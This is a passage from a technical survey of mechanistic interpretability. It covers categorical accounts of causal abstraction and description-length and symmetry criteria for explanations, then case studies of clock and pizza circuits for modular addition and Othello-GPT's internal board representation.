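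A diagram doesn't explain a model until somebody says what its parts mean. Tull and colleagues distinguish an abstract interpretation, which gives meanings to wires and boxes ("this wire carries brightness"), from a concrete one, which gives meanings to particular values ("0 is dark and 1 is bright"). Either interpretation can be incomplete. Decision trees and small linear models are easy to understand because their wires and boxes come with meanings. We can draw a transformer the same way, but its attention heads don't usually come with meanings.

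Where the parts do have meanings, the diagram supports several kinds of explanation. If no path leads from A to D, A can't affect D. We can also replace one box with another and see what changes, which generalises the interventions used in causal abstraction. A third kind uses equations between diagrams to prove what the output must be. Suppose that in a story, Alice is with Bob and Bob is in the garden. One equation lets us replace "Where is Alice?" with "Where is Bob?", and another lets us replace "Where is Bob?" with "the garden". This derivation explains the model's answer, provided the model obeys the equations at least approximately.

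This approach is hard to use on ordinary neural networks. Almost everything in them connects to everything else, so arguments from missing paths rarely apply, and the equations need boxes with known meanings. Tull and colleagues also repeat a warning from Freiesleben and colleagues that there may be no reason to expect a network trained only to perform a task to learn human concepts. They see more promise in models built from meaningful parts, but describe learning such structure from data as a difficult open problem. Their paper is therefore more useful for describing what an interpretable model would look like than for explaining existing networks.

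### Causal abstraction as a commuting square

Two members of the same group have since used this language to compare a low-level model with a high-level one. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, start from queries, which are the questions we can put to a model, such as what it outputs on some input or what it outputs after an intervention. Each high-level query Q_H has a matching low-level query Q_L, and the two must satisfy

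τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

Here τ is the alignment map, which corresponds to the currency conversion. The square is the same kind as the one for the two tills, and the whole abstraction is a natural transformation.

One of their examples, taken from earlier work, is a petition. In the low-level model, 99 people vote yes or no after seeing two advertisements, and a final variable counts the yes votes. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the total exceeds 49. Suppose we intervene so that 20 people in the first group vote yes, while the advertisements produce 15 and 16 yes votes in the other two. Counting individual votes gives 51, so the petition passes. Setting the first group's count to 20 in the high-level model also gives 51. It makes no difference to the total which 20 people voted yes, so the high-level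 model can leave that out.

A slightly simpler model that recorded only whether most of each group voted yes would fail. It would record yes votes of 17, 17 and 0 the same way as 33, 33 and 0, since both give a majority in the first two groups and none in the third. But the totals are 34 and 66, so the first petition fails and the second passes. Therefore, no rule for the final result could make the square commute.

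Lorenz and Tull show that several existing definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of this square, including the one based on interchange interventions. They also prove that abstractions can be chained, so if a model made of features is an abstraction of the neurons, and an algorithm is an abstraction of that model, then the algorithm is an abstraction of the neurons. This supports Olah's hope of using low-level findings as a foundation for claims about larger structures, since researchers could check a long explanation one level at a time.

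The main new idea is a stricter requirement called component-level abstraction. The two models must answer queries consistently, and each rule of the high-level model must also correspond to a particular piece of the low-level diagram. These pieces must fit together in the right way.

The difference shows up when two rules share a step. A network might add tax to a price once and then send the result to both the receipt and the accounts, while the high-level model has one rule for getting from the price to the receipt and another for getting from the price to the accounts. The network and the high-level model respond in the same way to interventions on the price, the receipt and the accounts. But if we replace each rule with the piece of the network that carries it out, we get a diagram that adds the tax twice. Lorenz and Tull consider several sets of criteria for when two diagrams are equal.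 Under the criteria suited to models that involve chance, adding the tax once and adding it twice are different diagrams, so the component-level match fails. Under the looser criteria for deterministic models, the diagrams are equal and the match succeeds.

They think the looser rules are natural for neural networks, which are usually deterministic. But the stricter rules may be more useful for explaining networks. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks differed partly in whether a network handles one regularity in one place or in several. The same two-rule account would fit both kinds of network under the looser rules, so distinguishing them would require the stricter ones.

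Recasting causal abstraction this way doesn't solve its problem with flexible maps. The alignment map has to be deterministic and reach every high-level value, but it doesn't have to be simple. For concepts spread over many neurons, Lorenz and Tull allow reversible recodings as long as the recoded model has no circular dependencies. The enormous lookup tables that can fit any algorithm to a network are also reversible recodings. The equations define a correct match clearly, but a researcher still needs some other reason to reject a match that a contrived map produces.

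### Making labels agree with behaviour

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose one such reason for preferring an explanation, which is that it has the shortest total description. They begin with the same split between a model's wiring, S, and its behaviour, C. They write ⟦f⟧ for the function that a box f in the wiring computes.

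There are then two ways to explain a box. The map I_S gives it a label according to its place in the wiring, while the map I_C looks only at the function it computes and describes that. The central condition is that the two must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Without this condition, a researcher could call a box a colour detector because of where it sits, without checking whether it detects colour. The condition also requires boxes that behave identically to have the same label. In the circuit for the equality puzzle, all three XNOR gates would have the label "are these two equal?", and the wiring would show that the third compares the results of the other two.

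Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, because we could label every box "a mathematical function" and never be wrong. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add that someone must be able to rebuild each box from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε:

d(⟦f⟧, rebuilt f) ≤ ε for every box f

The distance d measures how far the rebuilt function is from the real one. Researchers can measure it on ordinary inputs, or on interventions if they want the explanation to be right about causes. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar practical test when they tried to simulate neurons from written descriptions.

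Gauderis and colleagues say that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This holds exactly only when the tolerance is zero, meaning that each part is rebuilt without error. Suppose ten boxes in a row each double their input, and each rebuilt box adds an error of 0.01. Each later box doubles the error it receives, so the final output is off by 10.23. A deep network could amplify errors in a similar way, so researchers would have to check the whole explanation as well as its parts.

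A larger difficulty is that what counts as "every box" depends on how we divide the model into boxes. Existing methods differ in how closely their parts must match those of the original network, and Gauderis and colleagues describe what each method can miss.

| Method | What has to match the original model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | No internal part | Different mechanisms that compute the same function |
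| Analysis of attention heads | The model's own parts, unchanged | Functions that cross the boundaries between parts |
| Transcoders (networks that each imitate one MLP layer) | The behaviour of each part | Patterns that span several parts |
| Attribution graphs (maps of how learned features influence each other) | Only the behaviour of the whole | Which original parts do the work |
| Transformers trained with most weights at zero | Nothing, because the model is new | How any existing model works |

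We could therefore explain every part of an attribution graph perfectly and still misdescribe the steps inside the original network. Being faithful to each part guarantees explanatory faithfulness only if the parts belong to that network.

### When a shorter description is a better one

Many divisions into parts could pass these tests, so Gauderis and colleagues choose among them by description length. They first set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the explanation that takes the fewest bits. Nobody can directly measure the length of the best explanation for a person, so they use a total that can't be smaller:

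L(M, I) = L(D) + Σ L(⟦f⟧) + L_int

L(D) is the length of the description of the wiring diagram D. The sum adds the lengths of the descriptions of what each box computes, and L_int is the length of the description of how to translate those boxes into human terms. Anyone who has all three can work out the explanation, so their total length is an upper bound on the information in the explanation. However, reducing this bound doesn't guarantee that the explanation contains less information.

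They call a change to the wiring a refinement if it keeps the model's behaviour the same, and a compressive refinement if it also reduces the representation cost L_rep, which is the wiring and the boxes together. A compressive refinement from model M to model M′ makes the total no longer, and so counts as an improvement, exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

This is the parsimony criterion. It requires the bits saved on the model to cover any extra bits needed to translate its new parts.

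For example, a layer with six inputs and six outputs has a 6×6 table of 36 weights, which takes 288 bits to store at 8 bits each. If we can reorder the inputs and outputs so that every nonzero weight falls inside one of two 3×3 blocks, we need only 18 numbers, or 144 bits. We also have to record which inputs and outputs belong to which block. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six inputs and 20 ways to choose three of the six outputs, so specifying one of the 400 combinations takes about 9 bits. Using the blocks therefore saves about 135 bits.

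If one block handles colour and the other shape, they will probably be easier to describe than the original table, and the change clearly improves the explanation. If neither block corresponds to anything people have a word for, translating them might take more than 135 extra bits, and the change would then make the explanation worse.

The threshold also depends on whether we count the bits needed to describe the boxes and wires. Gauderis and colleagues count 16 bits for each box or wire in their own example. The original table is one box with two wires, and the two blocks are two boxes with four wires, so the blocks need 48 more bits, which reduces the saving from 144 bits to 96. An extra 110 bits for translation would therefore be acceptable if we left out the boxes and wires, but not if we included them.

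Their example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 features. Written as one table, it takes 2,096 bits. A version with a shared intermediate step takes 1,824 bits, but the part that identifies the colour also uses the intermediate result for the animal. Cutting this connection removes eight weights and a wire, which reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the two tasks. The model's behaviour stays the same only if those eight weights had no effect.

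Counting bits in the same way favours simplifying the diagram further. Because the classifier is linear, we can multiply the two remaining steps for the animal together into a single table of 64 numbers. The colour needs another 64. With two boxes, three input wires and two output wires, the total is 1,136 bits. This version gives the same answers and is much shorter, but it omits the intermediate step. The strictest form of refinement wouldn't allow us to merge the two steps, since each old box must correspond to something in the new diagram. But both it and the relaxed form, which checks only the behaviour of the whole, would allow us to go directly from the big table to the shorter version. Preferring shorter descriptions can therefore favour an explanation that leaves out a step the network takes.

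The paper's most ambitious claim is that compression can be guaranteed to improve explanations. The guarantee holds if the code used to measure a model's length ranks models in the same order as people would rank them by ease of translation, because a shorter model is then at least as easy to translate. But to know that a code has this property, we would need to know what people find easy to translate, which nobody can measure yet. Gauderis and colleagues motivate the assumption with the conjecture of explanatory optimism, and acknowledge that if it fails for a model, compression with such a code will also fail.

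They also need to keep the wiring from becoming enormous when they split a model into simple boxes. They cite a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a polynomial number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. The wiring therefore doesn't have to grow exponentially, but the result doesn't show that a trained network uses such a breakdown or that a search would find one. A polynomial number of parts can also be far more than anyone could read.

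Counting the bits needed to describe a translation offers a possible way out of the non-linear representation dilemma, though. A ten-layer alignment map takes many bits to describe, so it would have to save at least that many elsewhere. Researchers could then compare complicated and simple maps on a single scale instead of setting a complexity limit by hand. The scale would still depend on the chosen encoding, but researchers would at least have to state their assumptions.

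So far, this is a theory with one small numerical example. Gauderis and colleagues haven't tested it on a large language model or measured how hard people find the resulting parts to understand. To make the search practical, they suggest tensor networks, which represent large tables as connected smaller ones. The search still starts from the weights and works upward to find simple parts. The approach may be most useful for supplying candidate algorithms that researchers can test with causal abstraction.

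### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a position paper from the same workshop, start from the person who has to understand the model. By a symmetry, they mean a transformation that preserves some structure. They propose that a model is interpretable to a particular user if it satisfies four conditions:

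1. **Inference equivariance.** The user can predict the model's answers. Translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict must give the same result as running the model and translating its answer.
2. **Information invariance.** The model can replace its raw input with a much smaller summary that contains everything relevant to the answer.
3. **Concept-closure invariance.** Translation between the model's concepts and the user's must keep them attached to the same things. "Black" can become "noir", which applies to the same objects, but not "un".
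4. **Structural invariance.** The model must belong to a class of models that the user can reason about.

Inference equivariance is another commuting square, with a person's mental model in place of the high-level algorithm. Without other conditions, it would be infeasible to check, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. Information invariance requires a summary, which is meant to reduce the number of cases. Barbiero and colleagues also add a condition about structure because, they say, predicting a model's answers isn't enough for understanding how it works.

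Their example of structural invariance is a model that computes whether two bits differ. A student who can reason only with weighted sums can't reproduce it, because no weighted sum with a single cut-off separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. A researcher who can also use a function whose graph bends can reproduce it exactly. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

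These conditions exclude many kinds of explanation. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails because pixels aren't concepts people use. Feature-attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its importance, fail because they don't provide a smaller summary. Even with readable features, sparse autoencoders fail if an arbitrary neural network still connects those features to the answer, because a list of concepts doesn't include the steps between them.

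Gauderis and colleagues object that the symmetries are better suited to designing new models than to explaining existing ones, since nothing guarantees that a trained network has them. They prefer a scale on which every model has some description length and some models are easier to explain than others. They also argue that their framework recovers a counterpart of each symmetry, but the match for structural invariance looks weak. They derive that counterpart from separating wiring from behaviour, which does not ensure that the student can follow the wiring.

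Both frameworks take facts about people as given. Barbiero and colleagues assume that we know which kinds of model a user can reason about, and the parsimony criterion requires knowing how hard each part is to translate for that user. The condition that a user can predict the model's answers is the easiest to test experimentally. Researchers could give people two explanations of the same network and compare how well people predict its answers with each one on new inputs, including ones the network gets wrong.

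## Modular addition: several circuits, one abstract description

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, adding 10 and 3 gives 1, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. Small neural networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers have examined their weights and proposed several step-by-step explanations of how they do it. These explanations conflict, so modular addition is a good case for asking whether networks with different circuits can still share a knowledge structure.

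### Numbers on circles

The networks don't receive 20 and 45 as quantities. Each number is a separate token with its own embedding, a vector that starts out random and changes during training, and nothing in the input shows that 21 comes after 20. After training, the embeddings often contain circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle once in order, 6.1 degrees apart. At frequency 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A circle suits the task because 0 follows 58. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies that found this arrangement. Language models also store numbers partly on circles.

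Two networks trained on the same data can use different circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes a network's learned frequencies to its random starting weights.

### The clock procedure

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible problems with modulus 113, then worked out its algorithm from the weights. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later named this algorithm the clock, because it adds the two numbers' angles much as an hour hand moves on from 10 by three hours. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

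cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

With modulus 59 and frequency 1, 20 sits at (−0.530, 0.848) and 45 at (0.080, −0.997). The identities turn these into (0.803, 0.596), which is where 6 sits. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The answer 6 scores 1, but 5 and 7 score 0.994, so a tiny error could produce a wrong answer. Networks avoid this by adding the scores from several circles. With the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, for example, 6 scores 3 in total and no other answer scores more than 1.94.

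Nanda's team found five important frequencies in their network and tested the explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five from the outputs greatly increased the prediction error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. When the team replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used waves of a single frequency, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

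The weights also showed that the clock circuit had been growing since about pass 1,400 through the training data, although the network's accuracy on new problems stayed low until about pass 9,400 and then rose sharply, a pattern called grokking. Accuracy rose when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

### The pizza procedure

The clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another position. Zhong's team trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed and equal. This network can't use attention to multiply, but it can easily average two vectors and take absolute values, since two neurons can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

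The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 3 + 3 and 20 + 45 both give 6 modulo 59. At frequency 1, the midpoint of 3 and 3 is the position of 3, at 18.3 degrees. The midpoint of 20 and 45 is (−0.2253, −0.0745), on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre. The algorithm gets its name because the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

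The network now has to give the same answer for both sides of the line. Zhong's team describe a simple way to do this with absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), compute

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 20 and 45, α is 0.151 and β is 0.105. The point (α, β) lies at 35.0 degrees, and the nearest number on the circle is 6, at 36.6 degrees. Trained networks use a more elaborate version of this approximation, but their scores come close to

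pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock score multiplied by a signal strength, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which equals the midpoint's distance from the centre. Since 20 and 45 differ by 25, the signal strength at frequency 1 is 0.24, and the right answer, 6, scores 0.24 instead of 1. Two inputs that differ by 29, such as 20 and 49, are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is almost at the centre and the signal strength is only 0.03. All 59 possible answers then score between −0.03 and 0.03, while the clock score for the right answer is still 1.

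### How several circles cover the weak inputs

Numbers that are opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another. The three main circles in the pizza network that Zhong's team examined had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Putting these into the formula gives the following signal strengths:

| Difference between the inputs | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
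| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Each circle almost fails at some difference between the inputs, but another circle provides a usable signal there. For inputs that differ by 29, the right answer scores 0.91 in total and the runner-up 0.70. This margin is enough to pick the right answer, though it is much narrower than the clock's 3 against 1.94.

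Zhong's team checked this by removing circles from the embeddings. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of problems right, and its accuracy fell to zero at the particular differences between the inputs where the formula predicts failure. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The team identified a network with ordinary attention as a clock. It got 100% right with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

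### Telling a clock from a pizza

Both networks answer every problem correctly before they are damaged, and a good fit between a formula and a network's scores isn't enough to tell the two procedures apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in an ideal pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula explains the same share for an ideal clock network, so someone who tried only one formula might reasonably think it was right.

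On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong's team also measured how much the right answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. The pizza formula predicts that this ratio will be very low. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

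When the team gradually increased the influence of attention, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and some may have combined the two. Many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular embeddings. The criterion was strict, requiring each of the embeddings' four main directions to follow a single wave almost perfectly, but the clock and the pizza still don't account for every network that learns to add.

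### One algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Their claim goes further than the Platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns shared representations but not the steps that use them.

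The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us break a modular problem into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 uniquely identify any number from 0 to 90. If dividing by 7 leaves 3, the number must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If dividing by 13 leaves 10, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and then finding the number that fits both results.

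This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken's team propose that networks use an approximate substitute for the lists: numbers that are close together on a circle. Here are the five numbers centred on 6 on each of the pizza network's main circles:

| Frequency | Numbers closest to 6 on the circle |
|---|---|
| 17 | 51, 58, **6**, 13, 20 |
| 3 | 25, 45, **6**, 26, 46 |
| 44 | 14, 10, **6**, 2, 57 |

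Only 6 is in all three groups. In a real network, each neuron's response fades gradually with distance round the circle instead of stopping sharply at the edge of a group. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

A few circles are enough even for a large modulus. McCracken's team prove that if the frequencies are random and each contributes a clock score, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, as long as the number of frequencies m satisfies

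m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 59 needs four frequencies and a modulus of 5,900 needs only eight. The number required grows with the logarithm of n, as does the largest number of smaller problems into which the ordinary theorem could divide a modulus.

Their experiments covered multi-layer perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers, including the architectures that Zhong's team had associated with clocks and pizzas. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was close to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. In most settings, the team could replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although later layers of transformers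 also needed waves that depended on a + b. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact remainder groups. This tendency is the most specific evidence for a connection with the Chinese remainder theorem.

A perceptron with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings is an exception to the logarithmic pattern. It uses every available frequency, so it uses 29 when the modulus is 59. Adding trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken's team don't know why.

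A follow-up suggests that the circuits are also more alike than they first seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons of a single frequency in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. In both networks, the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock formula would put them all on the rim. Moisescu-Pareja's team found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

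That undermines the clock as an account of the first hidden layer, but the two published networks behaved differently when they had only one circle. Two networks can start from the same disc but differ in how much a midpoint's distance from the centre affects the final scores.

The claim that all these networks share an algorithm is also weaker than it sounds. McCracken's team acknowledge that any neuron whose response follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate remainder groups, so most of the experimental evidence is evidence only that the neurons are periodic. The abstract algorithm does exclude a memorised table of answers, and it predicts how many frequencies to expect. But it covers both the clock and the pizza because it leaves out the steps on which they differ.

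### Comparing networks without stating their algorithm

Whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail we include when we describe it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks can implement them.

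To apply this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring similarity by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other and back. If p is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is at least as similar, the score is

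congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, neither network's variant should be consistently more similar, so p is about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If a network's own variant is more similar 90% of the time, the score is 0.2, and if it is always more similar, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list and the other two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting algorithm and one that looks for duplicates averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a complete match.

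On the task of predicting which of two names comes next in a sentence, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies of the models' circuits had found the same division. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times its size. Some exceptions were unexplained, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium.

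Sun and Toneva didn't test modular addition, and their method might not settle whether a clock and a pizza are equivalent. They say the level of the comparison depends on the changes used to make the variants. A clock could count as a variant of a pizza only if those changes can alter how a network combines the two inputs on each circle. Researchers also need to know which components matter for the task before they can make the variants, so they still have to examine the circuit to some extent.

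### Where the abstract description helps

The abstract description helps us predict how unexamined networks will work. If one network uses frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the next will probably use different ones, but we can expect it to combine several frequencies in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating model, which adds numbers shown as pictures, combines periodic features through the same trigonometric identities.

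Predicting failures requires the more detailed account. If damage left a pizza network with only its frequency-17 circle, the pizza formula predicts errors when the two inputs differ by 26 or 33. The abstract algorithm doesn't predict these errors because it doesn't specify how signal strength depends on the inputs.

Researchers also reached the abstract description by studying circuits. McCracken's team first hypothesized that networks use exact remainder groups when the modulus has suitable factors. They changed this hypothesis after finding that neurons behaved in much the same way whether or not their frequencies fit those factors.

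The abstract description of modular addition also helped researchers understand networks that multiply modulo a prime. These networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked complex because researchers had analysed the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network can be seen to be doing addition on circles.

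## Othello and taxi routes: does a model compute with the world it represents?

Adding two numbers requires only those numbers, but the right next step in a game or a journey also depends on what has happened so far. A move that was legal five turns ago may be illegal now, so a model that predicts legal moves would benefit from keeping a record of the current situation. Researchers call such an internal record a world model and have looked for one in networks given only lists of moves, turns or positions.

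People often confuse three claims about world models. The first is that information about the situation can be decoded from the network's activations. The second is that the network uses this information to choose its output. The third and most ambitious is that the network updates the information by the rules of the world, so that it also gets unfamiliar situations right. The first can be true without the second, just as a passenger may carry a street map without opening it. The second can be true without the third, since a driver may follow a route marked on a map without being able to plot another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish tracking the state of the world from grasping the principles that connect its facts.

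| Test | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Decode the situation from the activations, and compare with an untrained network | The information is present |
| Edit the decoded situation and check whether the output changes to match | The network uses it |
| Compare what the model allows after two histories that lead to the same situation | The model's behaviour follows the rules |
| Trace how neurons and attention heads work out the situation | The network applies the rules by a general procedure |

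The claim about rules needs two tests because a network could reach the right result in every situation through many separate shortcuts.

### A board decoded from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

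Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

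Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from a layer's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, but 25.4% of the time on the untrained network. The probe evidently couldn't work out the board from the traces of past moves that an untrained network preserves, so training the network had made the board much easier to extract.

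To find out whether the network uses the board, the team edited it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc. They changed the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the same board with a black disc on E6, and α sets the size of the step. Unlike an interchange intervention, this method doesn't copy activations from another game, so it can create positions that no game could reach. The team then compared the network's most likely moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, and counted both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Over 1,000 boards, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 boards that legal play can't produce, it was 0.06 instead of 2.59.

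This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. Flipping one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the discs around it, so an edit that just pushed the network towards a fixed set of moves would usually fail. The method is also less open to parasite features, because Li and colleagues trained their probe to read the board, not to change the output.

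### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. Linear probes never got above about 75% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", but a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer when the labels were "mine" for the player about to move and "theirs" for the opponent.

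A black disc is "mine" when it is Black's turn and "theirs" when it is White's. To get colour from ownership, a probe has to determine whether "the disc is mine" and "it is Black's turn" are both true or both false, which no linear probe can do. The network's labels also suit the task better than colours, since the rules are the same for both players. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's past moves, and others only to the opponent's.

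The new labels made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations at every layer, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors. This supports the linear representation hypothesis for this network, and shows that a failure to find a concept may only mean the researcher looked for the wrong one.

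Later work distinguished between representing the board and using that representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear code for the board even in a one-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. That is good evidence that different models represent the same board, but it doesn't show how any of them computes the board's state.

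Even Othello-GPT may not always depend on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer from which they could correctly read the whole board, and the earliest from which they could read all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the team checked only the squares that made each move legal. Late in a game, most empty squares have discs on several sides, so the network may have a simpler way to guess which moves are legal. Editing the internal board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network probably combines the board with other ways of finding legal moves.

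### Many local rules

A team that reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 found that the network is much messier than the tidy high-level account of it. In that account, the network follows a game as a person would and then lists the legal moves. A person would keep a picture of the board and update it after each move, looking in all eight directions from the new disc and flipping whatever it traps.

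One neuron in the second layer, for example, becomes active when somebody has just played A4 and B4 and C4 already have discs on them. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning they belong to the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a disc at the end of a row tends to capture its neighbours. But the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it sometimes pushes the wrong way and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to this part of the board, not to similar rows elsewhere.

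The second half of the job, getting from the board to the legal moves, looks similar. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs can each make some move legal. Across 60,000 boards, the team found 610 neurons that each detected, almost perfectly, a group of arrangements that make the same move legal. Neurons in just three layers covered about three quarters of the arrangements. Removing one of these neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and left other moves almost unchanged. Removing one from the last layer usually raised the probability of its move instead.

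*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends this work with decision trees, which are sets of if-then tests. If a tree that receives the true board can predict when a neuron is active, the neuron follows a rule someone can write down. These results describe the network's parts well, but they don't exclude a compact general procedure elsewhere in it. The 2024 team acknowledged this, though their best guess was that the network had only a large collection of rules of thumb. Language models may do arithmetic with a similar collection.

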